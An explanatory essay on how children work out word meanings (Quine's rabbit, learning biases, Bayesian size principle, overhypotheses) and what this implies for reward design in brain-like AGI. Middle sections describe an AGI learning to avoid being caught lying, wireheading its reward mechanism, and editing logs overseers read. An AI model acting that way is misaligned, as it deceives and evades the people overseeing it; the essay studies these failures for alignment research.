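# How children work out what words refer to, and what this implies for designing AI reward signals

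## Why one example leaves a word, or a reward, ambiguous

Word learning is the part of language acquisition in which children find out what words refer to. Toddlers do this without being given definitions. They hear a word while something is happening, and after a few such occasions, sometimes only one, they use it much as adults do. Philosophers and psychologists find this hard to explain because what a child sees and hears on any one occasion is compatible with many meanings.

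Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. Many AI systems learn from a reward, a number that a program raises when things go well and lowers when they go badly, and they come to favour whatever seems to raise it. But any record of rewards fits many ideas of what the rewards were for. A system that has learned the wrong idea can behave well for a long time, then pursue something its designers did not want in a situation its training never covered. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Children nearly always work out what a word refers to, so it is natural to ask how they do it and whether a designer could give a machine the same help.

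Children also resolve this ambiguity quickly. Carey's *Beyond Fast Mapping* (2011) puts a six-year-old's vocabulary at more than 6,000 words, while the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Word learning* (2012) give 10,000. Even the lower estimate works out at between three and four new words a day from the age of eighteen months. At that rate a child cannot test every possible meaning of every word, and Carey concludes that something must tightly constrain the meanings children consider.

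### Quine's rabbit

The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the puzzle its standard example in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is trying to translate the language of a people whom no outsider has studied, without an interpreter or a related language to help. A rabbit scurries by, and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess, but the word could also refer to an animal, white fur or something else in the scene.

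The linguist can rule out some of the rival meanings by saying "Gavagai?" in different situations and noting whether the speaker agrees. If the word means white fur, the speaker should agree in front of a white cat but not a brown rabbit. If it means animal, the speaker should agree in front of a dog as well as a rabbit.

More examples cannot rule out some other possible meanings. "Gavagai" might apply to rabbit stages, the brief slices that make up a rabbit's history, or to undetached rabbit parts. It might also name the single scattered object that all the world's rabbits compose, or the abstract quality of rabbithood. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit stage, an undetached rabbit part and so on, so a speaker who meant any of these would agree to "Gavagai?" in exactly the same circumstances as one who meant "rabbit". Pointing does not help either, because pointing at a rabbit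 also means pointing at a stage and a part of it.

Quine argues that the linguist can't settle whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or a rabbit stage by asking whether this gavagai is the same one as a moment ago. A rabbit would be the same and a rabbit stage would not, but to ask the question, the linguist must already have translated the local expression for "is the same as", and that translation is just as open. A yes implies that gavagais are rabbits if the linguist translates the expression as "is the same as", but rabbit stages if the linguist translates it as "is a stage of the same animal as". The linguist can always make the same answers fit a different meaning of one word by changing the translation of another.

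### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

One lesson of the story is that the linguist's evidence fits more than one hypothesis about what the speaker means. This is underdetermination, which is common in science. Quine drew a stronger lesson, the indeterminacy of reference, which is the claim that no fact settles which of the fitting interpretations is correct. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* (Bostrom, 1995) explains that the claim is that "there isn't anything there to be found", not that a finite investigator always lacks some of the evidence.

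Physicists' theories about unobservable things also go beyond the evidence, but Quine did not conclude that there are no facts about those things. In *Quine's Indeterminacy*, George (2014) traces the difference to Quine's view of what a claim about reference amounts to. For Quine, to say that "gavagai" refers to rabbits is just to adopt a translation manual that pairs "gavagai" with "rabbit". On this view, there is no further relation between word and animal for the manual to get right or wrong, so if two manuals fit everything speakers do or would do, both are correct. The step from underdetermination to indeterminacy therefore depends on this view, and someone who thinks reference is a real relation that holds whether or not anybody can detect it has no reason to take that step.

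Philosophers have not settled whether the rival schemes work equally well. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, reviews attempts by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor to show that they do not, along with later repairs to Quine's case. Bostrom judged that nobody had produced a good argument on either side.

Developmental psychologists took up underdetermination but not indeterminacy, because only underdetermination affects whether a child learns to use a word correctly. Anyone can check whether a child who learns "rabbit" goes on to use the word as other speakers do. The readings that survive all of Quine's tests agree, by definition, in every observable use, so a child could adopt any of them and still use the word correctly, and no experiment could show which one the child had adopted. *The whole-object, taxonomic, and mutual exclusivity assumptions as initial constraints* (Markman, 1991) cites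 Quine for a point about learning, that not even an intelligent adult, let alone a two-year-old, could find a word's meaning by weighing every hypothesis with an open mind and waiting for evidence to eliminate all but one.

Quine suggested that young children have no notion of a countable whole object until they master the grammar of counting, including plurals and words like "a" and "another". Until then, "book" would work for them as "water" does, as a label for a portion of experience. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) tested this in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*. They treated it as a claim about children's concepts, though they noted that Quine himself would not have spoken of concepts. If Quine was right, children with little of that grammar should generalize names for solid objects and names for pastes and gels by the same perceptual features.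 Instead, two-year-olds extended an object's name to things of the same shape and number, but largely ignored shape and number when the word had named a substance.

That result is evidence against Quine's conjecture about children. It does not affect his indeterminacy thesis, because rabbits and rabbit stages have the same shape. *Indeterminacy of translation and innate concepts* argues that even inborn constraints on learning would not answer Quine's argument unless someone also showed that experience could never modify them.

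### Mapping and extension

The child's problem has two parts, which the rabbit story combines. Mapping is deciding what a word refers to in the scene, such as the rabbit, its fur or its hopping. Extension is deciding how widely the word applies, whether to this one pet, all rabbits or all animals.

Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, shows that a word can remain ambiguous even after a child knows which object an adult is referring to. Suppose an adult points to the family pet and says "dog", and the child understands that the adult means the animal. The word could still be the pet's own name, or mean poodle, pet, mammal, spotted or tired. Verbs can be ambiguous in the same way. Chen, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Seeking Meaning*, imagine a visitor to a foreign park who sees a mother move part of a toy dog while repeating a word. Even if the visitor knows that the word refers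 to the mother's action, it could mean touching, holding, moving in general or moving a part in a particular way.

Wojcik, Zettersten and Benitez (2022) observe that studies of word learning often open with Quine's rabbit, teach a label for a visible thing, and then test only whether the learner can pick that thing out again. Success on such a test shows mapping, but it may be little evidence of extension, which requires the learner to go beyond what anyone has shown them.

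The best-known proposal about how children manage is that they do not start out neutral. Psychologists have described several biases:

- The whole-object bias is the expectation that a new word names an entire object and not its part, colour or material.
- The taxonomic bias is the expectation that a word extends to things of the same kind (another dog) and not to things that merely go together (the dog's lead).
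- The shape bias is the tendency to extend an object's name to other objects of the same shape.
- Mutual exclusivity is the tendency to take a new word as naming something that has no known name; researchers also call the behaviour the disambiguation effect.

Markman proposed three assumptions that rule out most hypotheses about a word's meaning before the child has to consider them: the whole-object bias, the taxonomic bias and mutual exclusivity. According to *Goldilocks Forgetting in Cross-Situational Learning*, later researchers softened these all-or-nothing constraints into principles that hold only with some probability.

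Quine described a rule of thumb close to the whole-object bias. In a later essay, quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies (2013)*, he explains that the linguist chooses "rabbit" by assuming that a short expression probably refers to an enduring object that moves as a whole against its background. In *Word and Object*, he treats a rule of this sort as a convenience for translators and warns against mistaking it for a law about how people speak. Psychologists instead proposed that the rule describes how children learn, a claim that can be true or false whatever one thinks about translation.

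Other people may also help. In joint attention, two people attend to the same thing, and each is aware that the other is doing so. A child who can tell what a speaker is attending to has fewer possible meanings to choose from. Some researchers doubt that children have to solve Quine's problem the moment they hear a word. *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning (2025)* describes statistical accounts in which children can leave a single naming unresolved and gather evidence over many.

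### How reward shapes value in a brain-like AGI

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that would have roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities and would learn and plan by algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked out a model of how such a machine would come to want things. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2026) uses this model to examine how those wants could go wrong.

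The model divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no content and acquires it within a lifetime. It mainly builds a world-model, a stock of concepts and expectations about how things behave. The steering subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It contains the reward function, a fixed rule that issues reward signals, such as negative ones for pain and positive ones for eating when hungry. In an AGI, programmers would write most of this rule.

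Rewards arrive only when something happens, but a planner has to judge things that have not happened yet. So the learning subsystem also acquires a value function, a learned estimate of how good a thought or plan is, trained on past rewards. The agent uses its world-model to generate plans, pursues those that the value function scores well, and drops the others. Rewards change the value of particular concepts in the world-model through a process called credit assignment. Credit goes to whatever the learner thinks caused the reward, and the learner can be wrong. In Byrnes's example, someone whom Tessa has punched will afterwards feel skittish around Tessa, or around her identical twin Jessa if they mistook Tessa for her.

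Not everyone accepts this theory. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk cites some support, such as a 2023 finding that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types lies in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. But the essay also calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and describes parts of it as unfinished, including the account of how particular social instincts arise from innate circuits. The theory's relevance to AI is also disputed. Byrnes expects that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not scale to true general intelligence and that developers will converge on a brain-like design. Many AI researchers think such a design is unnecessary, and the essay concedes that if they are right, the theory has little bearing on AI safety.

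### The lie that nobody notices

Suppose the designers of a brain-like AGI want it to be honest, and write a reward function that penalizes lying. Byrnes invites readers to compare this with a reward function that penalizes getting caught lying. In practice the two are the same, because only lies that a person or detector catches can be penalized. The table shows the rewards alongside two values the AGI might learn from them, counting a penalty as −1.

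| What the AGI did | Reward issued | Expected if lying is bad | Expected if getting caught lying is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lied, and someone noticed | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lied, and nobody noticed | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If the AGI's past contains only honest statements and detected lies, valuing honesty and valuing not getting caught lying both fit it perfectly. Any undetected lies count as evidence for the second value, which is the wrong one. A child learning "rabbit" from competent speakers is better off, since further examples of the word will tend to favour the right meaning.

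The problem arises when rewards depend only on outward behaviour, as Byrnes mostly assumes. A reward function that also depended on the AGI's thoughts could in principle penalize a lie that fooled everyone.

No reward history can exclude a further reading, which Byrnes phrases as "I like it when there's a ground-truth reward signal". This reading fits whatever the designers reward or penalize, because it only restates the record. A child could form a similar hypothesis that "gavagai" applies to whatever people call "gavagai". That hypothesis fits every use of the word, but it wouldn't help the child name anything new. The reading about reward, however, can affect behavior. An agent that values the signal itself has a reason to break into the mechanism that issues it, a failure known as wireheading.

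This is a case of underdetermination, not indeterminacy, though it may look like Quine's rabbit stages, an alternative that survives every possible test. There is a fact about whether the AGI would tell a lie it was sure nobody would catch, even if the reward record does not contain it. A follower of Quine might object that describing the machine's concept as "lying" is already translation. That may be right, but the designers are worried about what the machine will do, however its concept is described.

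### How far the parallel goes

A spoken label and a reward both arrive when many things are true at once, and nothing marks which of those things the label or reward belongs to. The child has to find the word's referent, much as credit assignment has to find the concept that will gain or lose value. Mistaking Jessa for Tessa is an error in this mapping. Both learners also depend on the concepts they already have. Byrnes points out that credit can go only to concepts in the AGI's world-model, which contains none early in training. An AGI with no concept of honesty cannot come to value it, however well its designers time the rewards.

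Extending a word to new objects corresponds to generalizing value to new plans. A child who has heard "dog" used of one poodle must decide whether it also applies to a spaniel. An AGI penalized for a few false statements must evaluate a misleading silence, or a plan to edit the logs that its overseers read. Byrnes expects the value function to judge such a plan by matching parts of it to older thoughts that had rewards attached, and argues that errors are most likely here, since an intelligent agent is always having new thoughts. A mistake is much more serious for an AGI, which may act on its wrongly extended values, than for a child who gets a puzzled look for calling a cat "dog".

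The parallel between words and rewards might fail in two ways, and experiments could test both. First, a speaker wants to be understood, so a child who works out what the speaker has in mind has also worked out what the word means. A reward function has no intentions. Second, although its designers do have intentions, Byrnes stresses that an AGI could understand exactly what they intended without adopting it as a goal. For example, it might know that they meant to discourage lying but still care only about not getting caught.

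The other difference is that nobody normally rewards a child for each correct guess. If children learn words without such rewards, word learning may mostly involve building the world-model, while the lying example concerns the value function, which is trained by rewards. The whole-object bias and related biases would then help explain how a child attaches a name to the right concept. Whether anything like them could help assign credit to the right concept would be a separate question.

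## Formal arguments about learning from few examples

The whole-object bias and the other biases are proposals about what children happen to assume. A more basic question is how much any learner, child or machine, must assume to learn a concept from a few examples. Part of the answer is mathematical and doesn't require experiments.

### Counting the possible meanings

Suppose a learner describes every situation by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a rabbit, something white or something moving. Ten features allow 2^10 = 1,024 different situations. A concept here is the set of situations a word applies to. Each situation can be in or out of the set, so there are 2^1,024 possible concepts, a number with 309 digits.

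A teacher goes through the 1,024 situations one by one, saying whether the word applies. Each answer rules out half of the remaining concepts, but it takes 1,024 halvings to get from 2^1,024 concepts down to one. After 1,000 answers, the learner still doesn't know whether the word applies in any of the last 24 situations, because the remaining concepts include every possible way of labelling them. A learner who considers all the concepts equally plausible therefore cannot generalize beyond the answers they have memorized.

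A learner who assumes that the word names one of the ten features is far better off, because four well-chosen cases always suffice. If the features are numbered from 1 to 10 in four-digit binary, the first case can contain exactly the features whose number has a 1 in the first place, the second case those with a 1 in the second place, and so on. The teacher's four answers then give the binary number of the right feature. Nobody chooses a child's examples this carefully, and children mostly hear a word when it applies. But if each wrong feature is present in half of the situations by chance, four positive examples still have a 56% chance of ruling out all nine wrong features, and seven have a 93% chance.

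Real scenes have far more than ten features. If a child's view of a scene amounts to a million bits, a learner who considered every conceivable meaning would need more examples than there are atoms in the known universe. Toddlers need only a handful, so they must be ignoring nearly all of those meanings.

Byrnes thinks most of this narrowing happens before anyone speaks. A child who has seen many teddy bears has a concept of them in their world-model, even without a word for it. When an adult points and says "teddy bear", that concept is already active, and the word attaches to it. People end up with similar concepts because their brains run nearly the same learning algorithm in similar surroundings. This account is compatible with the counting argument, since an algorithm that forms the concept of a teddy bear rather than one of the countless gerrymandered alternatives must favour some concepts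 over others. But it suggests that the biases may not be about words. Byrnes also doubts that anyone can describe the favoured concepts except as whatever the human algorithm produces. If so, programmers could not simply write them down for a machine.

Another objection is that the candidates need not be few if speaker and learner expect the same ones. For example, if Alice has to find Bob somewhere in the galaxy and both come from Earth, a two-word message from Bob, "the moon", may be enough. Similarly, a learner could have infinitely many candidate meanings, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and need only two yes-or-no questions on average to find the right one by asking about them in order. So the counting argument should be restated to require that the learner's probability be concentrated on a few meanings, however long the full list is. This concentration helps only if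 it matches the speaker's. If the speaker means the twentieth candidate on the learner's list, the learner will need twenty answers to identify it.

### The size principle

Besides eliminating meanings, examples can make one of the remaining meanings seem more likely. Suppose someone calls a dalmatian a "fep", then calls two more dalmatians "feps". The second and third examples eliminate no further meanings, because "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" all fit three dalmatians as well as they fit one. Yet after seeing all three, most people would suspect that "fep" means dalmatian.

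Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The learner begins with a prior, P(h), which is the probability of each hypothesis h about the word's meaning before any examples. After seeing a set of examples X, the learner multiplies the prior by P(X|h), the probability of seeing those examples if h were true:

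P(h|X) ∝ P(h) · P(X|h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. To find P(X|h), Xu and Tenenbaum assume that the examples are a random sample of the things the word applies to. If h covers |h| things, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/|h|, and the chance of drawing a particular series of n is (1/|h|)^n. If any example falls outside h, the probability is zero. For every hypothesis that covers all the examples, then:

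P(h|X) ∝ P(h) · (1/|h|)^n

This is the size principle. Smaller hypotheses gain on larger ones with every example that fits both.

Suppose there are 10 dalmatians, 100 dogs and 1,000 animals, and the learner starts out favouring "dog", with priors of 0.1 for "dalmatian", 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "animal". After one dalmatian, the products are 0.1/10 = 0.01 for "dalmatian", 0.8/100 = 0.008 for "dog" and 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001 for "animal". Dividing each product by their sum gives the second row of the table.

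| Examples of "fep" | Dalmatian | Dog | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| One dalmatian | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Two dalmatians | 0.93 | 0.07 | under 0.001 |
| Three dalmatians | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
| A dalmatian, a poodle and a terrier | 0 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 |

Each further dalmatian called a "fep" multiplies by ten the odds that the word means "dalmatian" rather than "dog", because there are ten times as many dogs as dalmatians. If "fep" meant "dog", three dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence. To decide whether a new object is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it. The probability that a dog of another breed is a fep is about 0.45 after one dalmatian, but less than 0.01 after three.

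A learner who uses the size principle still needs a prior. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner gave every possible set of objects the same prior, the best hypothesis would always be that the word applies only to the examples themselves, because they are the smallest set that covers the examples.

### Tests on adults and children

To test whether people reason this way, Xu and Tenenbaum introduced a puppet, Mr. Frog, who speaks another language and wants help picking out his toys. Participants saw one or three examples of a new word, then chose what else it applied to from 24 animals, vegetables and vehicles. Twenty-two university students took part in the first experiment, and 36 three- and four-year-olds took part in each of two others.

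The last experiment with children controlled for repetition. Children who see three examples usually hear the word three times, so they might just be counting how often the word and a dog-like appearance go together. The experimenter therefore named one object three times in one condition and three different objects once each in the other. The table gives the percentage of test objects to which participants extended the word. "Everyday kind" means the level of "dog" or "pepper", which psychologists call the basic level.

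| Participants and examples | Same narrow kind | Same everyday kind | Same broad class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, one example | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Students, three of one narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one object named three times | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, three of one narrow kind | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Both the children and the students narrowed the word sharply after three similar examples, and the children did so even though they had heard it equally often in both conditions. Children extended the word to 75% of the other dogs when the three examples were different kinds of dog, and to 62% of the other animals when the examples were different animals. After one example, they were much less inclined than the students to extend the word to the everyday kind. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that the preference for everyday kinds may come from experience with how people use words,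 which would mean that at least part of the adult prior is learned.

The size principle should apply only when whoever chooses the examples knows what the word means. Xu and Tenenbaum tested this too. In one condition, the experimenter named three very similar objects. In the other, the experimenter named one and asked the child to find two more, promising a sticker for getting both right. To be safe, children picked objects that closely resembled the first. Both groups therefore had much the same three labelled examples, but the children who had chosen two of them extended the word more broadly, as did adults who had chosen two.

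This is the rational response. A learner who does not know what "fep" means cannot choose examples based on its meaning, and it is no coincidence that the chosen examples are all dalmatians. The extra examples are then equally probable under every hypothesis that covers them. In the numerical example, "dalmatian" and "dog" would stay at 0.55 and 0.44, their values after the teacher's first example, and the probability that "fep" applies to another breed of dog would stay at 0.45.

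The effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. The original adult study had only 14 participants. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated it five times with adults, four times online and once in person. All five effects were in the same direction, but only two were individually statistically significant, one of them from a preregistered experiment that recruited 500 people. Pooling these results with the original studies gave an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.53, conventionally a medium effect, compared with 1.49 in the original adult study.

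The narrowing from one example to three has also been controversial. Spencer, Perone and colleagues proposed that it comes from attention and memory rather than inference about samples. Seeing three dalmatians side by side makes them easier to compare, so their spots are easier to notice and remember. When the researchers showed the examples one at a time, as children usually encounter them, the narrowing disappeared and tended to reverse.

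Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, traced the disagreement to the order of the trials. Across 12 online experiments with 600 participants, they varied this order, the timing of the examples and other features that differed between the earlier studies. When examples appeared one at a time, the narrowing was still strong if people saw the single examples before the sets of three. When the sets came first, it vanished or reversed. Lewis and Frank think that people who had just seen three dalmatians did not treat the next lone dalmatian as the only example available. This answers the timing objection, but it does not fit the simple formula very well. Under that formula, three examples of one word should reveal nothing about how broad another word is, yet using a new word for the lone dalmatian made no reliable difference.

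The Bayesian account has been less successful at predicting how children change with age. It predicts that children who know more about a category will generalize more narrowly from several similar examples, but they generalized more broadly than both less knowledgeable children and adults. The experiments are good evidence that people sometimes use the size principle, but they do not show that it is the main way toddlers learn words.

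### Rewards and who chooses the examples

A teacher who calls something a "fep" has chosen it because the word applies. A reward function mostly marks events that result from the agent's own actions, which is closer to the condition in which children picked out objects and the experimenter told them whether they were right.

The calculation changes accordingly. Let h now be a hypothesis about what the reward is for. The probability of the agent's whole record splits into two parts:

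P(acts and rewards | h) = P(acts) · P(rewards | acts, h)

P(acts) is the probability of the agent's choices, each based on what it had learned by then. Those choices can depend on which hypothesis is true only through the rewards the agent has already seen, so P(acts) is the same for every h and cancels out. If rewards contain no errors, the second part is 1 for a hypothesis that fits the record and 0 for one that does not. The result does not depend on the size of h.

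Suppose the AGI whose designers penalize lying starts with a probability of 0.3 for "lying is bad" and 0.7 for "getting caught lying is bad". After a million honest statements and detected lies, the probabilities are still 0.3 and 0.7, because only the prior can favor one of two readings that agree about every past case.

Matters would be worse if designers chose the training cases themselves and built the AGI to treat them as a teacher's examples. Suppose there are 1,000 lies the AGI might tell, and people would notice 100 of them. The penalized lies all come from those 100. By the size principle, each example multiplies the odds that the penalty is for "getting caught" rather than "lying" by ten, so three examples multiply them by 1,000. If the penalty were for lying in general, it would seem a suspicious coincidence to the AGI that nobody ever penalized an unnoticed lie. The size principle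 helps designers when the concept they intend is the narrowest plausible one that fits the examples, but it works against them when they want the AGI to generalize beyond what people can check.

Children mostly hear what a word applies to, whereas an agent learning from rewards has the advantage of also finding out which acts bring no reward or a penalty. A single case can therefore rule out a wrong reading, if the agent encounters a case where the readings differ and the reward function scores it correctly. An undetected lie doesn't help, because the readings differ on it but the reward function scores it incorrectly.

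A value function need not calculate any of these probabilities, and Xu and Tenenbaum do not claim that the brain does so explicitly. Their model describes which conclusions the evidence supports. But an agent that behaves one way rather than another in an untested situation has a preference that did not come from its rewards. That preference acts as a prior, even if it results from which concepts the world-model contains or which of them were active when a reward arrived.

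### Where the prior comes from

A prior can itself be learned. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) starts from an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles, finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones, and then draws one black marble from a new bag. One marble would normally reveal little about the rest, but this person can reasonably conclude that they are all black, having learned from the earlier bags that marbles in the same bag have the same colour. This is an overhypothesis, a general expectation that narrows the hypotheses about each new case.

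Kemp and colleagues describe such expectations with two numbers. One, α, is small if each bag tends to be uniform and large if the colours are usually mixed. The other, β, is the proportion of black marbles across all the bags. For given values of α and β, the probability that the next marble is black after a single black draw is:

(1 + αβ) / (1 + α)

A learner with no experience of bags might start at α = 1 and β = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.75. After many uniform bags, α might fall to 0.02, and the same single marble would give 0.99. If the earlier bags had all been mixed and about a quarter black, α might be 10 and β 0.25, which gives only 0.32. The new bag provides the same evidence each time, so the differences come from what the learner has already found out about bags.

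If object names replace bags and shape replaces colour, the overhypothesis is a shape bias. Using data based on a training experiment with toddlers, the model acquired this bias from two examples of each of four categories, and could then extend a new name correctly from one object. Another version inferred from its data that there were two sorts of category, and extended names for solid things by shape and names for substances by material. The model also predicts that, for a fixed number of examples, the best way to teach that categories are uniform is to give two examples of as many categories as possible. One example of each would be useless, because it takes at least two marbles to see whether a bag is mixed.

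Something similar might work for rewards. An AGI could learn from many simple tasks that it is penalized for lying rather than for being caught, then carry this expectation over to harder tasks. The designers would need tasks in which they could penalize lies that the AGI's listener had missed. Even then, the penalties in every task would also be consistent with a rule against getting caught by the designers.

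Learning an overhypothesis also requires assumptions. The model of the marbles included a weak assumption that bags are fairly uniform. The model of object names could already classify an unfamiliar shape as a shape and an unfamiliar colour as a colour, so it could compare objects on those features. Another level could explain how a learner acquires these starting points, but the levels have to stop somewhere. Kemp and colleagues conclude that some overhypotheses must be innate, and would keep adding levels until the top one is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate.

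This shows that a learner needs a prior, but not that any particular bias is innate. A two-year-old could have learned the preference that guides her word learning, building on something inborn that is very different. The prior also doesn't have to be specific to language, since the same formulas apply to marbles and nouns. Xu and Tenenbaum think it plausible that the same methods of inference serve many kinds of learning. They leave open whether word learning also needs principles of its own, and whether a word that fits none of a child's concepts might prompt the child to form a new one.

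A preference for simple rules is one candidate for a general prior. In *Logical word learning*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2021) combined it with the assumption that examples are drawn from the word's true extension, and applied the resulting model to family terms in English, Turkish, Pukapuka and Yanomamö. The model learned the terms, but like children, it at first used some too narrowly and others too broadly. Given realistic information about families, it also went through another stage seen in children, who may accept a kindly old man as a grandpa even if he is nobody's relative. Mollica and Piantadosi did not design the model to make these mistakes. The comparison with children is rough, because no study had directly tested how narrowly or broadly they apply family terms.

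## Experiments on whole objects, kinds and shape

Psychologists mostly use a forced-choice test to find out which meanings children favour when they generalize from one example. An experimenter shows a child something, gives it an invented name ("This is a dax") and asks for "another dax" from two or three things, each of which matches the first in a different way, such as in shape or material. With two options, a child who picked at random would pick each about half the time, so a rate well above 50% shows a preference.

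Two-year-olds can do this test, but the experimenter decides which meanings they can express. A child who thinks neither thing is a dax still has to pick one.

### Whole objects and their parts

Markman and Wachtel (1988) tested the whole-object bias by using a new word for an object and asking preschoolers whether it meant the whole object or only a particular part. Children who had no name for the object usually took the new word as its name, while those who already had one were more likely to apply the word to the part, an effect of mutual exclusivity.

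Preschoolers could have learned from the people around them to expect new words to name whole objects. *Relations Among Word Meanings in Early Lexical Development* (Waxman and Senghas, 1992) points out that adults tend to give an object's everyday name first and anchor later words to it. The expectation is usually right, and a child who starts without it has plenty of chances to learn it.

Hollich, Golinkoff and Hirsh-Pasek (2007) therefore tested younger children, aged 12 and 19 months, and measured where they looked instead of asking them to choose. Each infant heard a new word for an object made of two parts. Either part could have been an object on its own, and one was much more eye-catching than the other. When infants of either age later heard the word again, they looked longer at the whole object than at either part alone. They showed no such preference when they heard a different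 new word. Most children say their first words at around 12 months, so the younger infants would have had to learn this bias from very few words, if they learned it from words at all. However, the experiment tested only mapping, not extension.

### Kinds, scenes and shapes

Left to themselves, preschoolers often group things that belong to the same scene, such as a cow with milk or a chair with the person sitting on it. Psychologists call these thematic relations. Markman and Hutchinson (1984) tested whether hearing a word would change this. They showed preschoolers a cow, for example, and then a pig and some milk. Half of the children heard a puppet call the cow a "dax" and had to find "another dax". The rest heard no name and had to find "another one". Those who heard the word chose the pig more often. According to Bloom and Kelemen (1995), supporters of the taxonomic bias took this as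 evidence that the bias is specific to word learning rather than part of a general way of sorting things.

But a pig also looks more like a cow than milk does, so the children might have been choosing by shape. Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) gave an unfamiliar object an invented name and asked which other objects, of various shapes, sizes and textures, the name applied to. Young children extended the name mainly to objects of the same shape, even if their size or texture was different.

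Two later studies tested whether children extend a new word by shape or by kind. Baldwin (1992) gave preschoolers a new word for a familiar object, then had them choose between an object that looked similar and one of the same broad kind that looked different. They chose the look-alike 54% of the time. Imai, Gentner and Uchida (1994) gave three- and five-year-olds a new word for a carrot, then had them choose between a nail (similar shape), a rabbit (same scene) and a potato (same kind). They chose the similar shape on 62% of trials. If these choices reflect what children think words mean, "carrot" would at first mean something like "carrot-shaped thing" to them.

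Cimpian and Markman (2005), in *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning*, argued that the test itself produced this result. A preschooler may not realize that carrots and potatoes are both vegetables, and may doubt that a nail could share a carrot's name. Seeing no good answer, the child picks whatever most resembles the carrot. In an earlier unpublished study by Chouinard, 43% of participants were unwilling to choose anything, and many searched the room for a better answer.

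To test this, Cimpian and Markman showed 24 three- to five-year-olds photographs of familiar objects. Half the children saw each object alone, and half saw it in a natural setting. Some objects, such as a coin, had simple outlines, and others, such as a bicycle, had slightly more complex ones. The table gives the percentage of trials on which children chose an object of the same shape over one of the same broad kind.

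| Objects | Shown alone | Shown in a setting |
|---|---|---|
| Simple outline | 71% | 46% |
| More complex outline | 54% | 46% |

Only the 71% result differed reliably from chance. In a second experiment, another 24 children could also put their sticker on a blank sheet of paper to show that the puppet's object wasn't there. With three options, chance was 33%. The children chose the same shape on 25% to 38.5% of trials, depending on the pictures.

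The groups were small, and in the first experiment the combined effect of outline and setting was significant when the researchers compared sets of pictures but not when they compared children. The children in that experiment did not reliably choose the same kind either. Cimpian and Markman thought this was because the categories were too broad, and in later experiments children preferred a differently shaped object if it belonged to the same everyday kind as the first.

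Familiar objects cause another difficulty, because a child who hears a puppet call a birthday cake a "sud" can translate "sud" as "cake". *Children's hypotheses about word meanings* reports that three- and four-year-olds favoured everyday kinds only when they could translate the new word into a familiar one.

So the 62% is weak evidence that children take words to name shapes. This criticism applies less to Landau and colleagues' finding, because their objects belonged to no kind the children knew. With such objects, even a child who believes that words name kinds has good reason to go by shape, since things of the same kind usually look alike.

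### How reliable the shape bias is

*Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias* (Abdelrahim and Frank, 2024) is a meta-analysis of the published experiments. The fuller version covers 71 papers and 486 results from children aged 14 months to six and a half years. For solid objects, the pooled effect size was 0.60, a medium effect, so the shape bias does not depend on a few famous studies.

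The results vary widely, though. Sampling error accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and most of the rest remains unexplained. Age made no reliable difference, contrary to the usual assumption that the bias strengthens as children learn more nouns. This is only weak evidence against that assumption, because studies of different ages use different tasks and only about an eighth of the results came from children under two. Small studies tended to report larger effects, perhaps because researchers were less likely to publish small studies that found nothing. If so, the true effect is smaller than 0.60.

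The shape bias may not be specific to words. In *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?* (2003), Diesendruck and Bloom asked some three-year-olds to extend a new name and others to find an object of the same kind, without naming anything. Both groups chose by shape, and two-year-olds did the same. Diesendruck and Bloom conclude that children rely on shape because they believe it is a good sign of an object's kind. Other researchers have found that the preference weakens when they ask children only which objects are alike. The findings are compatible if asking for the same kind makes children think about kinds, as a name does, while asking for something similar does not. On this reading, the bias comes from children's beliefs about objects, which are part of their world-model, and a new word prompts them to use those beliefs.

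More recent evidence suggests that toddlers use what they know about kinds when they learn names. Yuile, Kueser and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Leveraging in Novel Word Learning*, taught 135 two-year-olds words for unfamiliar animals, drinks, fruits and vehicles, then measured whether they looked at the right picture when they heard each word. The children did better in categories where they already knew more words, even after the researchers accounted for how many perceptible features each thing had. Having more of these features gave additional help only to children with smaller vocabularies.

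### Words the biases would block

A child who followed these biases without exception could not learn most of a language. The taxonomic bias would rule out "Fred" and "she", which refer to individuals rather than kinds. The whole-object bias would rule out "milk", "finger" and "forest", as well as verbs such as "hit". The shape bias would lead the child to misapply "uncle", which depends on kinship rather than shape.

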